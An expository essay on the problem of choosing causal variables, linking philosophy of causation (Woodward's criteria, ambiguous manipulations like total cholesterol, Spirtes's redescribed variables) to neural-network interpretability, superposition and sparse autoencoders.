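# Choosing causal variables for neural networks: criteria, causal feature learning and the status of interpretability's features

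## Causal variables, interventions and the activations of a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a text, into an output through a long sequence of simple arithmetical steps, whose settings are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how those steps produce the network's behaviour, and many of its explanations are causal. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a language model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may have been caused by an internal quantity that represents toxicity, or by surface signs that often accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. The model is far more likely to behave well in new situations in the first case.

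Both explanations presuppose that someone has divided the numbers inside the network into quantities that can be causes. The network's code doesn't specify this division, and a different one can lead to different causal conclusions. Philosophers of causation call this the problem of variable choice and have mostly discussed it with examples from medicine and everyday life.

### Variables, equations and interventions

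A causal variable is a quantity with two or more mutually exclusive values that can stand as cause or effect in a causal model. Whether a lamp is on is a variable with two values; the temperature of a room has a great many. A causal model combines a set of variables with a set of structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable as a function of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) works through the case of a gas grill:

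- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and the connection, the igniter and the presence of meat are each 0 or 1. As in a computer program, the equals sign assigns the value of the right-hand side to the variable on the left. Turning the knob therefore changes the flame, but lighting the grill some other way does not turn the knob. A causal graph is a drawing of the same model, with an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left. It shows which variables depend on which, but not how. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. If we remove Gas level, the knob becomes a direct cause of the flame.

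An intervention sets one variable directly, cuts it off from its usual causes, and affects the outcome only through that variable. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with a constant. Suppose the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, somebody has pressed the igniter and the meat is on, so the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. Now suppose somebody burns kerosene in the grill to get a low flame instead. Flame = 1 replaces the flame's equation and the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because changes travel only forward along the arrows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this intervention as do(Flame = 1).

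The notation distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. A storm is more probable when a barometer reading is low, because low air pressure causes both. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make a storm more probable. In symbols, P(storm | reading = low) is greater than P(storm), while P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm).

A real system has no equation to delete, so we need a rule for which manipulations count as interventions. The philosopher James Woodward proposed four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out. Let I be a process that changes X, carried out to learn whether X causes Y.

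- I alone fixes the value of X, and the usual causes of X no longer affect it.
- I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. Handing patients a pill breaks this condition if the attention helps them recover while the drug does nothing.
- I does not itself have a cause that affects Y by a route bypassing X. An experimenter who watches the air pressure and moves the barometer needle to match it breaks this one, and the needle will go on predicting storms.
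- I leaves all other causes of Y at the values they had, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

These conditions use causal terms, so they cannot reduce causation to something simpler. An experimenter can still use them, because checking them doesn't require knowing beforehand whether X causes Y.

### One railway, two verdicts

*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) discusses a train approaching a station. An engineer throws a switch that sends it down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin before the station, and the train arrives on time. The question is whether throwing the switch caused the arrival.

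One model of the railway has two variables, S for the switch (1 if thrown) and A for the arrival. No intervention on S changes A, so the switch is not a cause. A second model of the same railway adds LB and RB, which are 1 if something blocks the left or the right track. The equation becomes A = S(1 − LB) + (1 − S)(1 − RB). If RB is set to 1 and LB stays at 0, the train arrives only when S is 1. Under Halpern and Pearl's earlier definition, one event causes another if the second depends on the first under some suitable contingency, and a blocked right track can serve as the contingency. Throwing the switch can therefore count as a cause of the arrival even on a day when both tracks were clear. Under a later version of the definition, which also takes into account which contingencies are normal, the switch may no longer count as a cause.

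A modeller might instead have used one variable for "the train takes the left track" and another for "the train takes the right track". That choice also has a defect, because no intervention can put one train on both tracks.

Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that the choice of variables is partly subjective, since "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables." Once the variables are chosen, the world determines the equations. They still hold that some choices are worse than others, because a poor choice produces equations that mislead about what interventions would do, and a critic can point to the misleading prediction. Woodward proposes a list of criteria for choosing variables in much the same spirit.

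### Activations, neurons and directions

A network computes a vector of numbers at each layer, one per neuron, called the activation. In a language model, each layer has a separate activation at each token position (a token is a word or a piece of one). A layer with *d* neurons has a *d*-dimensional activation space, whose points are the possible activations. The program that runs the network already has the form of a causal model, because each number is a fixed function of numbers computed earlier. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat the whole computation as one very large causal graph.

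Researchers can read every number in that graph and overwrite any of them. Overwriting a neuron in the middle of a run meets Woodward's conditions about as well as any experiment could. The experimenter's code fixes the value, the earlier layers no longer affect it, the rest of the layer stays as it was, and any later change has to pass through the altered number. The experimenter has to avoid choosing the value based on the input, however, because the input also affects the output by other routes. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or set the micro-variables (the system's detailed quantities) so precisely. They add that, in one sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network.

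Those facts fill a computer's memory but explain very little to a person. The open problem is therefore which macro-variables to use, rather than how to gain access. A macro-variable is a coarser quantity computed from many micro-variables.

A researcher can treat a layer's whole activation as one causal variable, or choose a single neuron, a group of neurons, a direction or a subspace. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and its value is how far the activation extends along a given line through activation space. A single neuron is a direction that lies along one of the axes. A subspace is spanned by several directions, so a variable of this kind has several coordinates. A layer of *n* neurons contains 2ⁿ groups of neurons, which is too many to search, and infinitely many directions.

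Researchers started with neurons, the apparently natural choice, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for looking further. First, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Second, the axes of some layers are arbitrary. Where no non-linear step acts on the neurons one by one, as with the vectors that stand for words, one can multiply the activation by an invertible matrix M and apply M⁻¹ before the next weights. The new network computes the same outputs from the same inputs, but all its neurons in that layer are different. A causal account based on those neurons would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice between equivalent networks.

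Interpretability researchers call their candidate variables features. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes, the word covers any meaningful piece of information that can be extracted from activations, without a strong commitment to a real factor behind it. The most common working assumption is that features are directions and that an activation is the sum of its active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors: subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". However, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent findings of features with a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

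### Superposition

A space of *n* dimensions can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles.

Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a small network. The network compresses a list of feature values *x* into a shorter vector *h* = W*x*, and is trained to reconstruct the list as max(0, Wᵀ*h* + *b*), where the columns of W are the feature directions and *b* is a set of learned offsets. In one experiment, *x* had five features of unequal importance and *h* had two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature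 was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Features stored this way interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are absent, each of its two neighbours therefore has a reading of 0.31 before any correction, and the other two have readings of −0.81. The max(0, ·) step removes the negative readings, and a negative offset can remove small positive ones. The scheme works as long as few features are active together.

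*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses the same kind of network and describes the boundary in general terms. The directions of the represented features can be perpendicular as long as the effective number of those features is no greater than the number of dimensions. Above that number, the directions must overlap, and the network may still leave some features out.

It is less certain how much of this holds in large models. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Later theoretical work largely assumes superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, for example, assumes that far fewer features are active at any moment than there are neurons, and that there are far fewer neurons than features in total. The overlap between features complicates causal analysis, because pushing an activation along one feature's direction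 also changes the readings along overlapping directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds more features than neurons, a researcher needs a list of directions longer than the list of neurons, and has to learn it from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained dictionary that does this. It rewrites an activation **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large set, plus an error:

**x** = z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + zₖ**d**ₖ + **e**

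Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, with a direction **d**ᵢ, which is the same for every activation, and a value zᵢ, which is zero for most activations and positive for the rest. (Most versions also add a constant vector.) The error **e** is whatever part of the activation the dictionary fails to reproduce. In the standard version, training holds the directions at unit length and minimises

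|**e**|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ)

over a large collection of activations. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction and the second rewards sparsity, meaning few active latents with small values. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active on each activation, which tends to make them easier to interpret, and lets the error grow. A smaller λ shrinks the error and spreads each activation over more latents. The researcher picks λ and the size of the dictionary, and the network itself does not dictate either number.

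This training involves no interventions. The dictionary learns from activations as they occur, without regard to what the network does with them afterwards, so Mueller and colleagues class the method as correlational. A latent becomes a candidate cause only when somebody changes its value and looks at the output. To change zᵢ to z′ᵢ, one adds (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)**d**ᵢ to the activation, which usually changes many neurons at once, including neurons that other latents also use. Earlier theories did not allow two macro-variables to draw on overlapping sets of micro-variables, so Geiger and colleagues had to extend the mathematics to cover such cases.

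The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the field's procedure as proposing internal variables, deriving predictions from them, and intervening to test the predictions. That seems right, but a successful test also depends on assumptions. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in interpretability, lists assumptions that such work commonly relies on, including that a feature does not break down into simpler ones and that the dictionary has captured every causally relevant feature.

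### When a summary preserves the causal facts

A simple model with a handful of macro-variables is a causal abstraction of a detailed model, such as the network, when matching interventions have matching effects in the two models. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) made this exact by requiring that intervening on the detailed model and then summarising give the same result as summarising first and then intervening on the simple model.

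Let X be the detailed variables and Y the summary variables. A function τ computes the summary from the details, and a second function ω translates each detailed intervention *i* into an intervention on the summary. The condition is

$$P^{\,i}_{\tau(X)} = P^{\,\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}_{Y} \quad \text{for every permitted } i.$$

The left side is the probability distribution of the summary after intervention *i* on the detailed system. The right side is the simple model's distribution under the translated intervention. If the network is deterministic and its input is fixed, both sides are single values. Rubenstein and colleagues also require that every intervention in the simple model correspond to at least one in the detailed model, and that ω preserve order, so that adding to an intervention in the detailed model never undoes the corresponding intervention in the simple model.

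One of their theorems concerns averages, and a small example illustrates the condition. Two quantities W₁ and W₂ cause two others, with Z₁ = 2W₁ + W₂ and Z₂ = W₁ + 2W₂. The proposed summary keeps only the average of the Ws and the average of the Zs. Setting the first average to 5 can mean setting the Ws to (5, 5) or to (10, 0). The Zs are then (15, 15) or (20, 10), and their average is 15 both times. The averages therefore obey a causal law of their own, in which the second is three times the first. If Z₂ were W₁ + 4W₂ instead, (5, 5) would give an average of 20, while (10, 0) would still give 15. Setting the average of the Ws to 5 would then have no definite effect on the average of the Zs, so no equation between the two averages could be right for both settings. The summary works in the original case because the coefficients of W₁ add up to the same total as those of W₂.

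Passing this test is a significant result for a set of macro-variables, but it depends on which interventions are permitted, and a summary that passes for a narrow set may fail for a wider one. Simplicity also plays no part in the test. A summary that keeps every detail passes automatically, so a network's individual neurons pass as a model of themselves. Rubenstein and colleagues say they offer no criterion for choosing among the summaries that pass, and hold that there is "no such thing as a 'correct' model". Interpretability researchers have since used the test to guide a search, training a function to find subspaces that behave like the variables of a proposed algorithm.

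Neurons can safely be treated as causes, but they mostly fail to provide useful explanations. Directions, subspaces and latents may provide better ones, but the procedures that find them are designed for other purposes, such as compact reconstruction, which leaves open whether these variables should be treated as causes.

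## Criteria for a good causal variable

To judge whether a direction or a latent can serve as a cause, we need criteria made for that purpose, and Woodward published a list of them in 2016. He treats the choice of variables as a matter of means and ends. The end is causal explanation, which for him means knowing what interventions would do, and a criterion is worth adopting if it helps with that. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, condenses the list to seven pieces of advice. A modeller should look for variables that:

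- are clear targets for intervention, so that there is a definite answer about what would happen if somebody set them;
- have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest;
- can be set independently of the values that other variables take;
- satisfy the causal Markov condition, which says that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect;
- allow causal relationships that are as close to deterministic as possible;
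- stand in relationships that stay the same when background conditions change;
- produce a graph that accurately represents which variables depend on which.

Woodward also favours sparse graphs, which have few arrows.

Some of his criteria apply to a single variable, such as whether it stands for a natural property or whether anyone can measure it. Most concern the relations among several variables, so nobody can approve a variable without knowing what else is in the model. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock, a homeowner's front door is stuck, and it opens if he gives it a solid push but not if he pushes normally. A variable with two values, solid push or no solid push, is enough to explain whether the door opens. If the model also includes a burglar alarm that goes off at any push, that variable no longer works, because "no solid push" covers both a normal push, which sets off the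 alarm, and no push, which doesn't. The modeller now needs three values, although nothing about the door or the pushing has changed.

### Independent settability and logical overlap

A set of variables has independent settability if each can take any of its values whatever values the others take. A causal model makes a prediction for every combination of settings, so if some combinations are impossible, some of its predictions describe situations that can't occur. One variable can cause another without violating this criterion. Air pressure moves a barometer's needle, for example, but a hand can still push the needle to any reading at any pressure.

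The variables in a causal model should not be related by definition, because interventions then cannot set them independently. Halpern and Hitchcock give an example in which H₁ is 1 if Martha says "hello" and H₂ is 1 if she says "hello" loudly. No intervention can set H₁ to 0 and H₂ to 1, because the value of one variable restricts the value of the other by definition rather than by causation. The philosopher David Lewis had already excluded such pairs from his theory of causation, since there would have been no loud "hello" without a "hello", yet saying "hello" does not cause saying it loudly. Lewis's theory needed an extra rule to exclude them, whereas for causal models the exclusion follows from what interventions are.

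Logical overlap also undermines the usual way of separating two causes, which is to hold one fixed and vary the other. Suppose a baby wakes up and we want to know whether the greeting or only its loudness woke it. With H₂ held at 0, we can compare a quiet "hello" with silence. With H₂ held at 1, H₁ cannot vary, because it makes no sense to remove the "hello" while keeping the loud "hello".

The causal Markov condition fails for the same reason. Suppose that, given all the direct causes of both variables, such as Martha's mood, the probability of a "hello" (H₁) is 0.6 and the probability of a loud "hello" (H₂) is 0.3. Neither variable causes the other, so the condition implies that they are independent given those causes. The probability of a loud "hello" without a "hello" should then be 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, but it is zero. Drawing an arrow from H₁ to H₂ would remove the discrepancy, but it would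 treat a definition as a cause, and we would still have to specify what the model implies for the impossible combination.

### The railway switch

Woodward uses the railway from the previous section to show how a logical overlap can produce a false cause. In the model with only S for the switch and A for the arrival, the switch was not a cause. Suppose a modeller adds L and R, which are 1 if the train takes the left or the right track:

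- L = S
- R = 1 − S
- A = max(L, R)

The engineer throws the switch, so S = 1, L = 1, R = 0 and A = 1. In several accounts of causation, the test for whether one event caused another is whether the second depends on the first when we freeze the variables on all but one path between them at their actual values. To test the path through L, we freeze R at 0. If S had been 0, L would also have been 0 and A would have been max(0, 0) = 0, so the arrival seems to depend on the switch.

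In that imagined case the switch points right, so the train is not on the left track. Freezing R keeps it off the right track too, even though nothing has derailed or blocked it. If a single variable records which track the train is on, there is only one path from the switch to the arrival and nothing to freeze, so the switch is no longer wrongly counted as a cause.

Merging such variables is sometimes a mistake. Halpern and Hitchcock also discuss Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. In a model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering, the throws play symmetrical roles and both count as causes. Adding a variable for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and another for Billy's gives the right answer, that only Suzy's throw was a cause. These two variables should not be merged into one that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if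 Billy's does. The values would not be mutually exclusive, since both rocks might hit, and neither value would apply if both missed. The model also could not represent separate interventions on the two hits. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) adds that a model with a separate variable for the bottle shattering at each moment gives the same verdict on Suzy and Billy.

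The two cases differ in which events can happen together. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* lists three conditions that everyone in this literature accepts: the values of one variable exclude one another, they cover all the possibilities, and the values of different variables are distinct, meaning they can occur together. All three depend on what counts as possible. If there can be only one train, "left track occupied" and "right track occupied" can't both occur, so they aren't distinct. If there might have been a second train, they are distinct, and the switch again passes the test for a cause, although most people would say it isn't one. McDonald therefore suggests judging a model relative to a stated set of background possibilities. I see no way to avoid this in the railway case, because logic alone doesn't determine how many trains there could have been.

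### Total cholesterol and ambiguous manipulation

A variable can be free of logical overlap with its outcome and still be a poor cause. The standard example comes from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004). Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the risk is LDL minus HDL. A total of 200 gives a risk of 120 if it is made of 160 LDL and 40 HDL, but a risk of 40 if it is made of 120 LDL and 80 HDL, so setting the total to 200 has no single effect on the risk. A manipulation is ambiguous in this sense when one value of the variable can be realised in several ways that have different effects on the outcome.

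Spirtes and Scheines's own version uses probabilities and only two levels of each kind.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In their imaginary population, HDL is high in 20 per cent of people and LDL in 40 per cent, independently of each other. The overall rate of heart disease is about 48 per cent. Setting everybody's total cholesterol to medium could reduce the rate to 10 per cent or raise it to 80 per cent, depending on how it is done. Among people who have a medium total without intervention, the rate is about 61 per cent, which matches neither result.

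A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If the drug produced a medium total by raising HDL and lowering LDL, the researchers would find a rate of 10 per cent, and their data would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total could produce a rate of 80 per cent. Randomisation protects against common causes of the treatment and the outcome, but the problem here is how the treatment is defined. Spirtes and Scheines consider more honest answers, such as reporting the whole range of possible effects, assigning probabilities to the different mixtures, or saying "can't tell".

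Holding one component fixed doesn't make total cholesterol a good causal variable either. If HDL stays at 40 while somebody sets the total to 200, LDL has to be 160, so the experiment is an intervention on LDL.

However, a sum can be a good variable for one outcome even if it is ambiguous for another. In a second version of the example, Spirtes and Scheines set the probability of heart disease at 0.1 for a low total, 0.3 for a medium total and 0.8 for a high one, whatever the mixture. Setting the total to medium now has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on Disease 1, another illness in the example, which depends on HDL alone and has a probability of 0.2 if HDL is low and 0.9 if HDL is high.

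The second version relies on an exact match between two probabilities, much as the averages in the previous section relied on matching coefficients. Standard methods for inferring causes from data assume faithfulness, which means that such matches do not occur. Strict faithfulness would rule out the total as a cause with a definite effect, so Spirtes and Scheines have to relax the assumption.

### Well-defined interventions

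Medical researchers often say that a causal claim needs a "well-defined intervention", but they disagree about what that is. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, gives an account in two parts. An intervention on X is well defined for studying the effect of X on Y if:

1. the effect of X on Y is sufficiently determinate under conceivable ideal interventions on X; and
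2. the researchers, with the resources they have, can identify that effect from the intervention in a reasonably unambiguous way, either directly or by some indirect method.

The interventions in the first part need not be feasible. Nobody can double the distance between the Earth and the Moon, but we can calculate from Newtonian mechanics how doing so would change the tides. By contrast, total cholesterol fails the first part for heart disease no matter how skilled the experimenter is. A variable can also fail it because people disagree about what the variable is. Intervening on a person's race might mean changing certain genes, or changing their upbringing and how others treat them, depending on what race is taken to be. These experiments would have different results.

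The second part concerns whether an experiment matches the question. Dong supposes, for the sake of argument, that a person's sex has a well-defined total effect on their choice of college subject, and a well-defined direct effect when prejudice is held fixed. Researchers might be able to estimate the total effect from existing data, but probably not the direct effect, because all their data come from societies where the prejudice exists.

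On this account, a variable can only be judged as a cause of a particular effect. Finding that interventions on total cholesterol have ambiguous effects on heart disease doesn't rule out using it as a cause of other outcomes, and finding that it works well for one outcome doesn't make it a good causal variable in general.

In a rival proposal, the statistician Paul Holland accepted only treatments as causes, meaning things an experimenter could in principle assign to a subject, such as a drug. He excluded attributes because nobody can change an attribute without changing other characteristics too. Dong objects that this would rule out mass and chemical composition, which have well-defined effects.

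The other proposal, which seems to match the lesson of the cholesterol case, requires that every way of setting X to a given value lead to the same distribution of outcomes. Results can fail this test for two reasons. X may have no definite effect on Y, in which case the researchers should usually change the variable. Or one of the experiments may have affected Y by a route that bypasses X, in which case they should improve the experiment or correct for its side effects. I think Dong is right to separate the two, since rejecting variables for inconsistency alone would mean discarding good ones because of flawed experiments.

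### Stability, determinism and sparse graphs

A causal relationship is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. Stability matters because a relationship that holds only in the conditions of one study is a poor guide to other conditions. Dong discusses the link between biodiversity and ecosystem stability. The two tend to go together, but habitats with equal diversity can differ in how their species interact, and therefore in how well they withstand disturbance. Diversity may still be a reasonable cause if the claim covers only ecosystems with similar interactions. A modeller can therefore respond to an unstable relationship by narrowing the claim or by replacing the variable.

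Preferring nearly deterministic relationships often means choosing finer variables. In the first cholesterol example, a medium total is compatible with a risk of either 10 or 80 per cent, and we can determine which from the two components. Even then, the outcome for an individual patient is still probabilistic.

Sparse graphs are more informative than dense ones. Ten variables allow at most 45 arrows in a graph without cycles. If all 45 are present, the causal Markov condition implies no independence among the variables. Each of the 3,628,800 possible orderings then gives a complete graph that fits the observations equally well, and only experiments or other knowledge can decide among them. Each missing arrow rules out a direct effect, which helps predict what an intervention, such as a drug, would leave unchanged.

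The cholesterol example has five variables, excluding the total: HDL, LDL, heart disease, Disease 1, and Disease 2, which depends on LDL alone. Their graph needs four of ten possible arrows. If a modeller replaced HDL and LDL with their sum and difference, Diseases 1 and 2 would each need two arrows instead of one. Sparseness is a reason to prefer the original description only if both descriptions are accurate, because leaving out a real dependence also makes a graph sparser.

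### Detecting ill-defined variables from independent noise

We can see the problem with total cholesterol because we know what the total is made of. Researchers often have only the aggregate, as with many economic statistics, and a poor variable can then lead them to the wrong causal graph. Suppose they measure only total cholesterol, Disease 1 and Disease 2. The two diseases are independent in the whole population but not among people with a medium total. On Spirtes and Scheines's figures, about 78 per cent of people in this group without Disease 1 have Disease 2, compared with 49 per cent of those with Disease 1. Someone with a medium total but without Disease 1 probably has low HDL and therefore high LDL, which causes Disease 2.

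From this pattern, a standard search algorithm would produce a graph with two arrows pointing into the total, one from each disease. That graph implies that the diseases affect cholesterol and that changing cholesterol has no effect on the diseases, both of which are false. The opposite graph, with the total as a common cause of the two diseases, violates the causal Markov condition, because it implies that the diseases are independent given the total, and they are not.

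Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, propose a way to notice the mistake. An ordinary variable in a causal model has some random variation of its own, from causes outside the model that affect no other variable directly. Total cholesterol has none, since all its variation comes from HDL and LDL. The measured variables therefore receive their variation as follows:

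| Independent source of variation | Total cholesterol | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDL | yes | yes | no |
| LDL | yes | no | yes |
| Disease 1's own | no | yes | no |
| Disease 2's own | no | no | yes |

No source affects only the total. If the diseases caused the total, it would normally have a source of its own, just as each disease does. Casini and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about the underlying variables, the lack of such a source and the pattern of dependence just described are together enough to show that the total is ill defined in this set. They call an aggregate ill defined when its components have different causal roles, so that treating it as a single cause gives false or uninformative results.

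The researchers have to derive the table from data, which is the hard part. Independent component analysis, a statistical technique for separating mixed signals, can recover such sources if they do not follow a normal distribution. But the standard form of the technique assumes at least as many measurements as sources, and here there are three measurements and four sources. The researchers also have to measure the right variables alongside the suspect one. If they measure dairy consumption, which raises LDL, in place of Disease 2, they can establish that dairy affects the total, but they cannot tell whether the total is an ill-defined cause of Disease 1, the disease is an ill-defined cause of the total, or the two share a common cause.

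Like Dong, Casini and colleagues make their verdict relative, so whether a variable is well defined depends on the model it appears in. In a model containing only dairy consumption and total cholesterol, total cholesterol is well defined, because eating more dairy raises LDL and so raises the total. A quantity that is ambiguous as a cause can therefore still be well defined as an effect.

### Requirements and matters of degree

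Some of these criteria must be met for a model to be meaningful at all. The values of a variable must exclude one another, and variables modeled as separate causes must not overlap logically. It must also be possible to set those variables independently, at least over the combinations for which the model makes predictions. If one of those combinations is impossible, the prediction for it is meaningless, and more data cannot fix that.

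A modeller can still put total cholesterol and its components in one diagram by using a different kind of arrow for definitions, as Spirtes and Scheines do. Dong points out that the definition of an intervention must then change too. Setting the total necessarily changes its components, and the new definition must not count this as a forbidden second route to the outcome.

The causal Markov condition is a narrower requirement. Search methods depend on it, and it assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that the model leaves out no common cause of its variables. If the condition fails, the model may therefore be missing a variable rather than containing a badly chosen one, and the modeller has to find out which.

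Stability, near-determinism and sparseness are matters of degree, and they can conflict. The definiteness of an effect is also a matter of degree, which is why Dong's account says "sufficiently determinate". Almost every large-scale variable has somewhat different effects depending on how it comes about and in whom. If all the ways of reaching a total of 200 gave risks between 79 and 81, doctors could ignore the difference, but they cannot ignore a range of 40 to 120. Coarse variables are often easier to measure and cover more cases, which may justify some ambiguity.

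Rice argues that scientists mostly choose from the variables that their data and mathematical techniques make available, and should claim only that a variable is the best of those. For example, a doctor who could measure only total cholesterol would have had to use it, and would first have noticed a problem when several well-run trials disagreed.

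## Redescribed, disjunctive and gerrymandered variables

Two sets of variables can both satisfy the previous section's criteria and still imply different causal relations. Spirtes showed in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (2007) that such differences arise when we redescribe a causal system in new variables without adding or losing information. This challenges the assumption behind Woodward's criteria in *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2015) that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis.

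### One system, two causal graphs

Let X be the temperature outdoors and Y the temperature in an unheated shed where some animals sleep. The weather determines X, and the animals make the shed warmer than the outdoors:

- X = e₁
- Y = X + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are independent influences from outside the model, and the graph has one arrow, from X to Y. Now define U = Y and V = X − Y. U is the shed's temperature under another name, and V is the outdoor temperature minus the shed's. Substituting gives:

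- V = −e₂
- U = e₁ − V

These equations also have the form of a causal model with independent outside influences, but the arrow now runs from V to U. Anyone who knows U and V can recover the old variables, since X = U + V and Y = U.

Suppose e₁ = 2 and e₂ = 1. The table shows the result of setting each variable on its own, in the model it belongs to.

| Action | X | Y | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
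| None | 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Set X to 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | −1 |
| Set Y to 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Set U to 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Set V to 4 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

U and Y are the same quantity, yet setting U to 0 has a different result from setting Y to 0. Setting Y alone means cooling the shed and leaving the outdoor temperature unchanged. Setting U alone means leaving V unchanged, so the shed and the outdoors must both become three degrees colder. To define an intervention, we therefore have to specify what stays the same as well as the quantity and its new value, and what stays the same depends on the other variables in the model.

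A defender of the old description might object that setting U is really an intervention on X by somebody who looks up e₂ and picks the outdoor temperature that will bring the shed to 0. That would break Woodward's rule against interventions that depend on another cause of the outcome. But a defender of the new description can make the same objection to setting Y to 0, which in the new terms is an intervention on V by somebody who looks up e₁.

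Spirtes begins with two particles whose positions, P₁ and P₂, have no causal arrow between them. The particles stay in place, and across many such pairs the positions are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. He redescribes the positions as C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂. If P₁ = 2 and P₂ = 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving only the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6. Changing C to 4 while keeping D at 8 requires moving both particles, so that P₁ = 0 and P₂ = 4.

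C and D also have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause. The positions are not a common cause, because C and D only redescribe them. The causal Markov condition in its usual form therefore fails for C and D, even though it holds for the positions.

Redescription gets more complicated when effects take time. If the shed takes an hour to respond to the weather, U and V each depend on the values both had an hour earlier, so the single arrow becomes a feedback loop. Spirtes works through a similar case, in which B = 3A + e after a delay. If we replace A and B with 2A + B and A + 2B, each new variable affects the other, and the outside influences on them are correlated.

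Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear structural equation models in general. Such a model has the form **x** = B**x** + **e**, where **x** lists the variables, **e** lists the outside influences and B is the matrix of direct effects. If M is any invertible matrix, the new variables **y** = M**x** obey

**y** = (MBM⁻¹)**y** + M**e**

which has the same form. B and MBM⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues, which determine whether a system with feedback settles into an equilibrium. If the undisturbed system settles in one description, it therefore settles in the other, so stability gives no reason to prefer either.

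### Interventions and simplicity as tie-breakers

Eberhardt asks whether the possibility of intervening or a preference for simpler systems could help select the variables. Interventions seem more promising, since a farmer can install a thermostat in the shed but can't cool the outdoors.

Spirtes considers a version of this argument for the particles. Each position belongs to a separate region of space, so somebody can change one without changing the other. Changing C while D stays the same requires coordinated movements in two places at once, and no reliable mechanism could produce them without a signal faster than light. He accepts that this might make the positions the right variables in that example, but he doubts that the argument extends to most causal research. The prediction for an intervention holds even if the intervention happens by accident, so it doesn't matter whether anybody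 can produce it reliably. People also rarely know which variable a law, a drug or a therapy manipulates. One drug might change only LDL, while another might change total cholesterol but not the difference between LDL and HDL. And many variables, such as a country's GDP and its inflation rate, don't belong to separate regions of space.

Another question is which real actions count as interventions in a given model. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) suggests that an action on a treatment must change the treatment as the model's intervention prescribes, without changing how the outcome depends on the treatment. The thermostat meets these conditions as an intervention on Y. In the new model it isn't an intervention on U, because it also changes V, which is not an effect of U. This favours the old description only if we already know that the thermostat acts on the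 shed's temperature alone. Someone who starts with U and V will instead classify it as a device that adjusts V.

Investigators can still prefer the variables that their equipment sets cleanly, but the choice of variables then depends partly on who is investigating. This criterion is little help in a neural network, because a program can change a weighted sum of neurons while holding another sum fixed about as easily as it can overwrite one neuron, and distance is not an obstacle.

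Simplicity favours some descriptions over others. Spirtes points out that a poor choice of variables tends to produce more arrows, feedback loops and correlated outside influences. When he wrote, no known search method was provably reliable for graphs with both loops and correlated influences. By this standard, A and B are better than their mixtures, and the hour's delay in the shed counts against U and V.

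Without the delay, however, the two descriptions of the shed are equally simple, with one arrow and two independent influences each. The test proposed by Casini and colleagues, which is whether a variable lacks independent variation, doesn't distinguish them either. In each model, the cause passes all its variation on to the effect, and the effect has one further source of variation.

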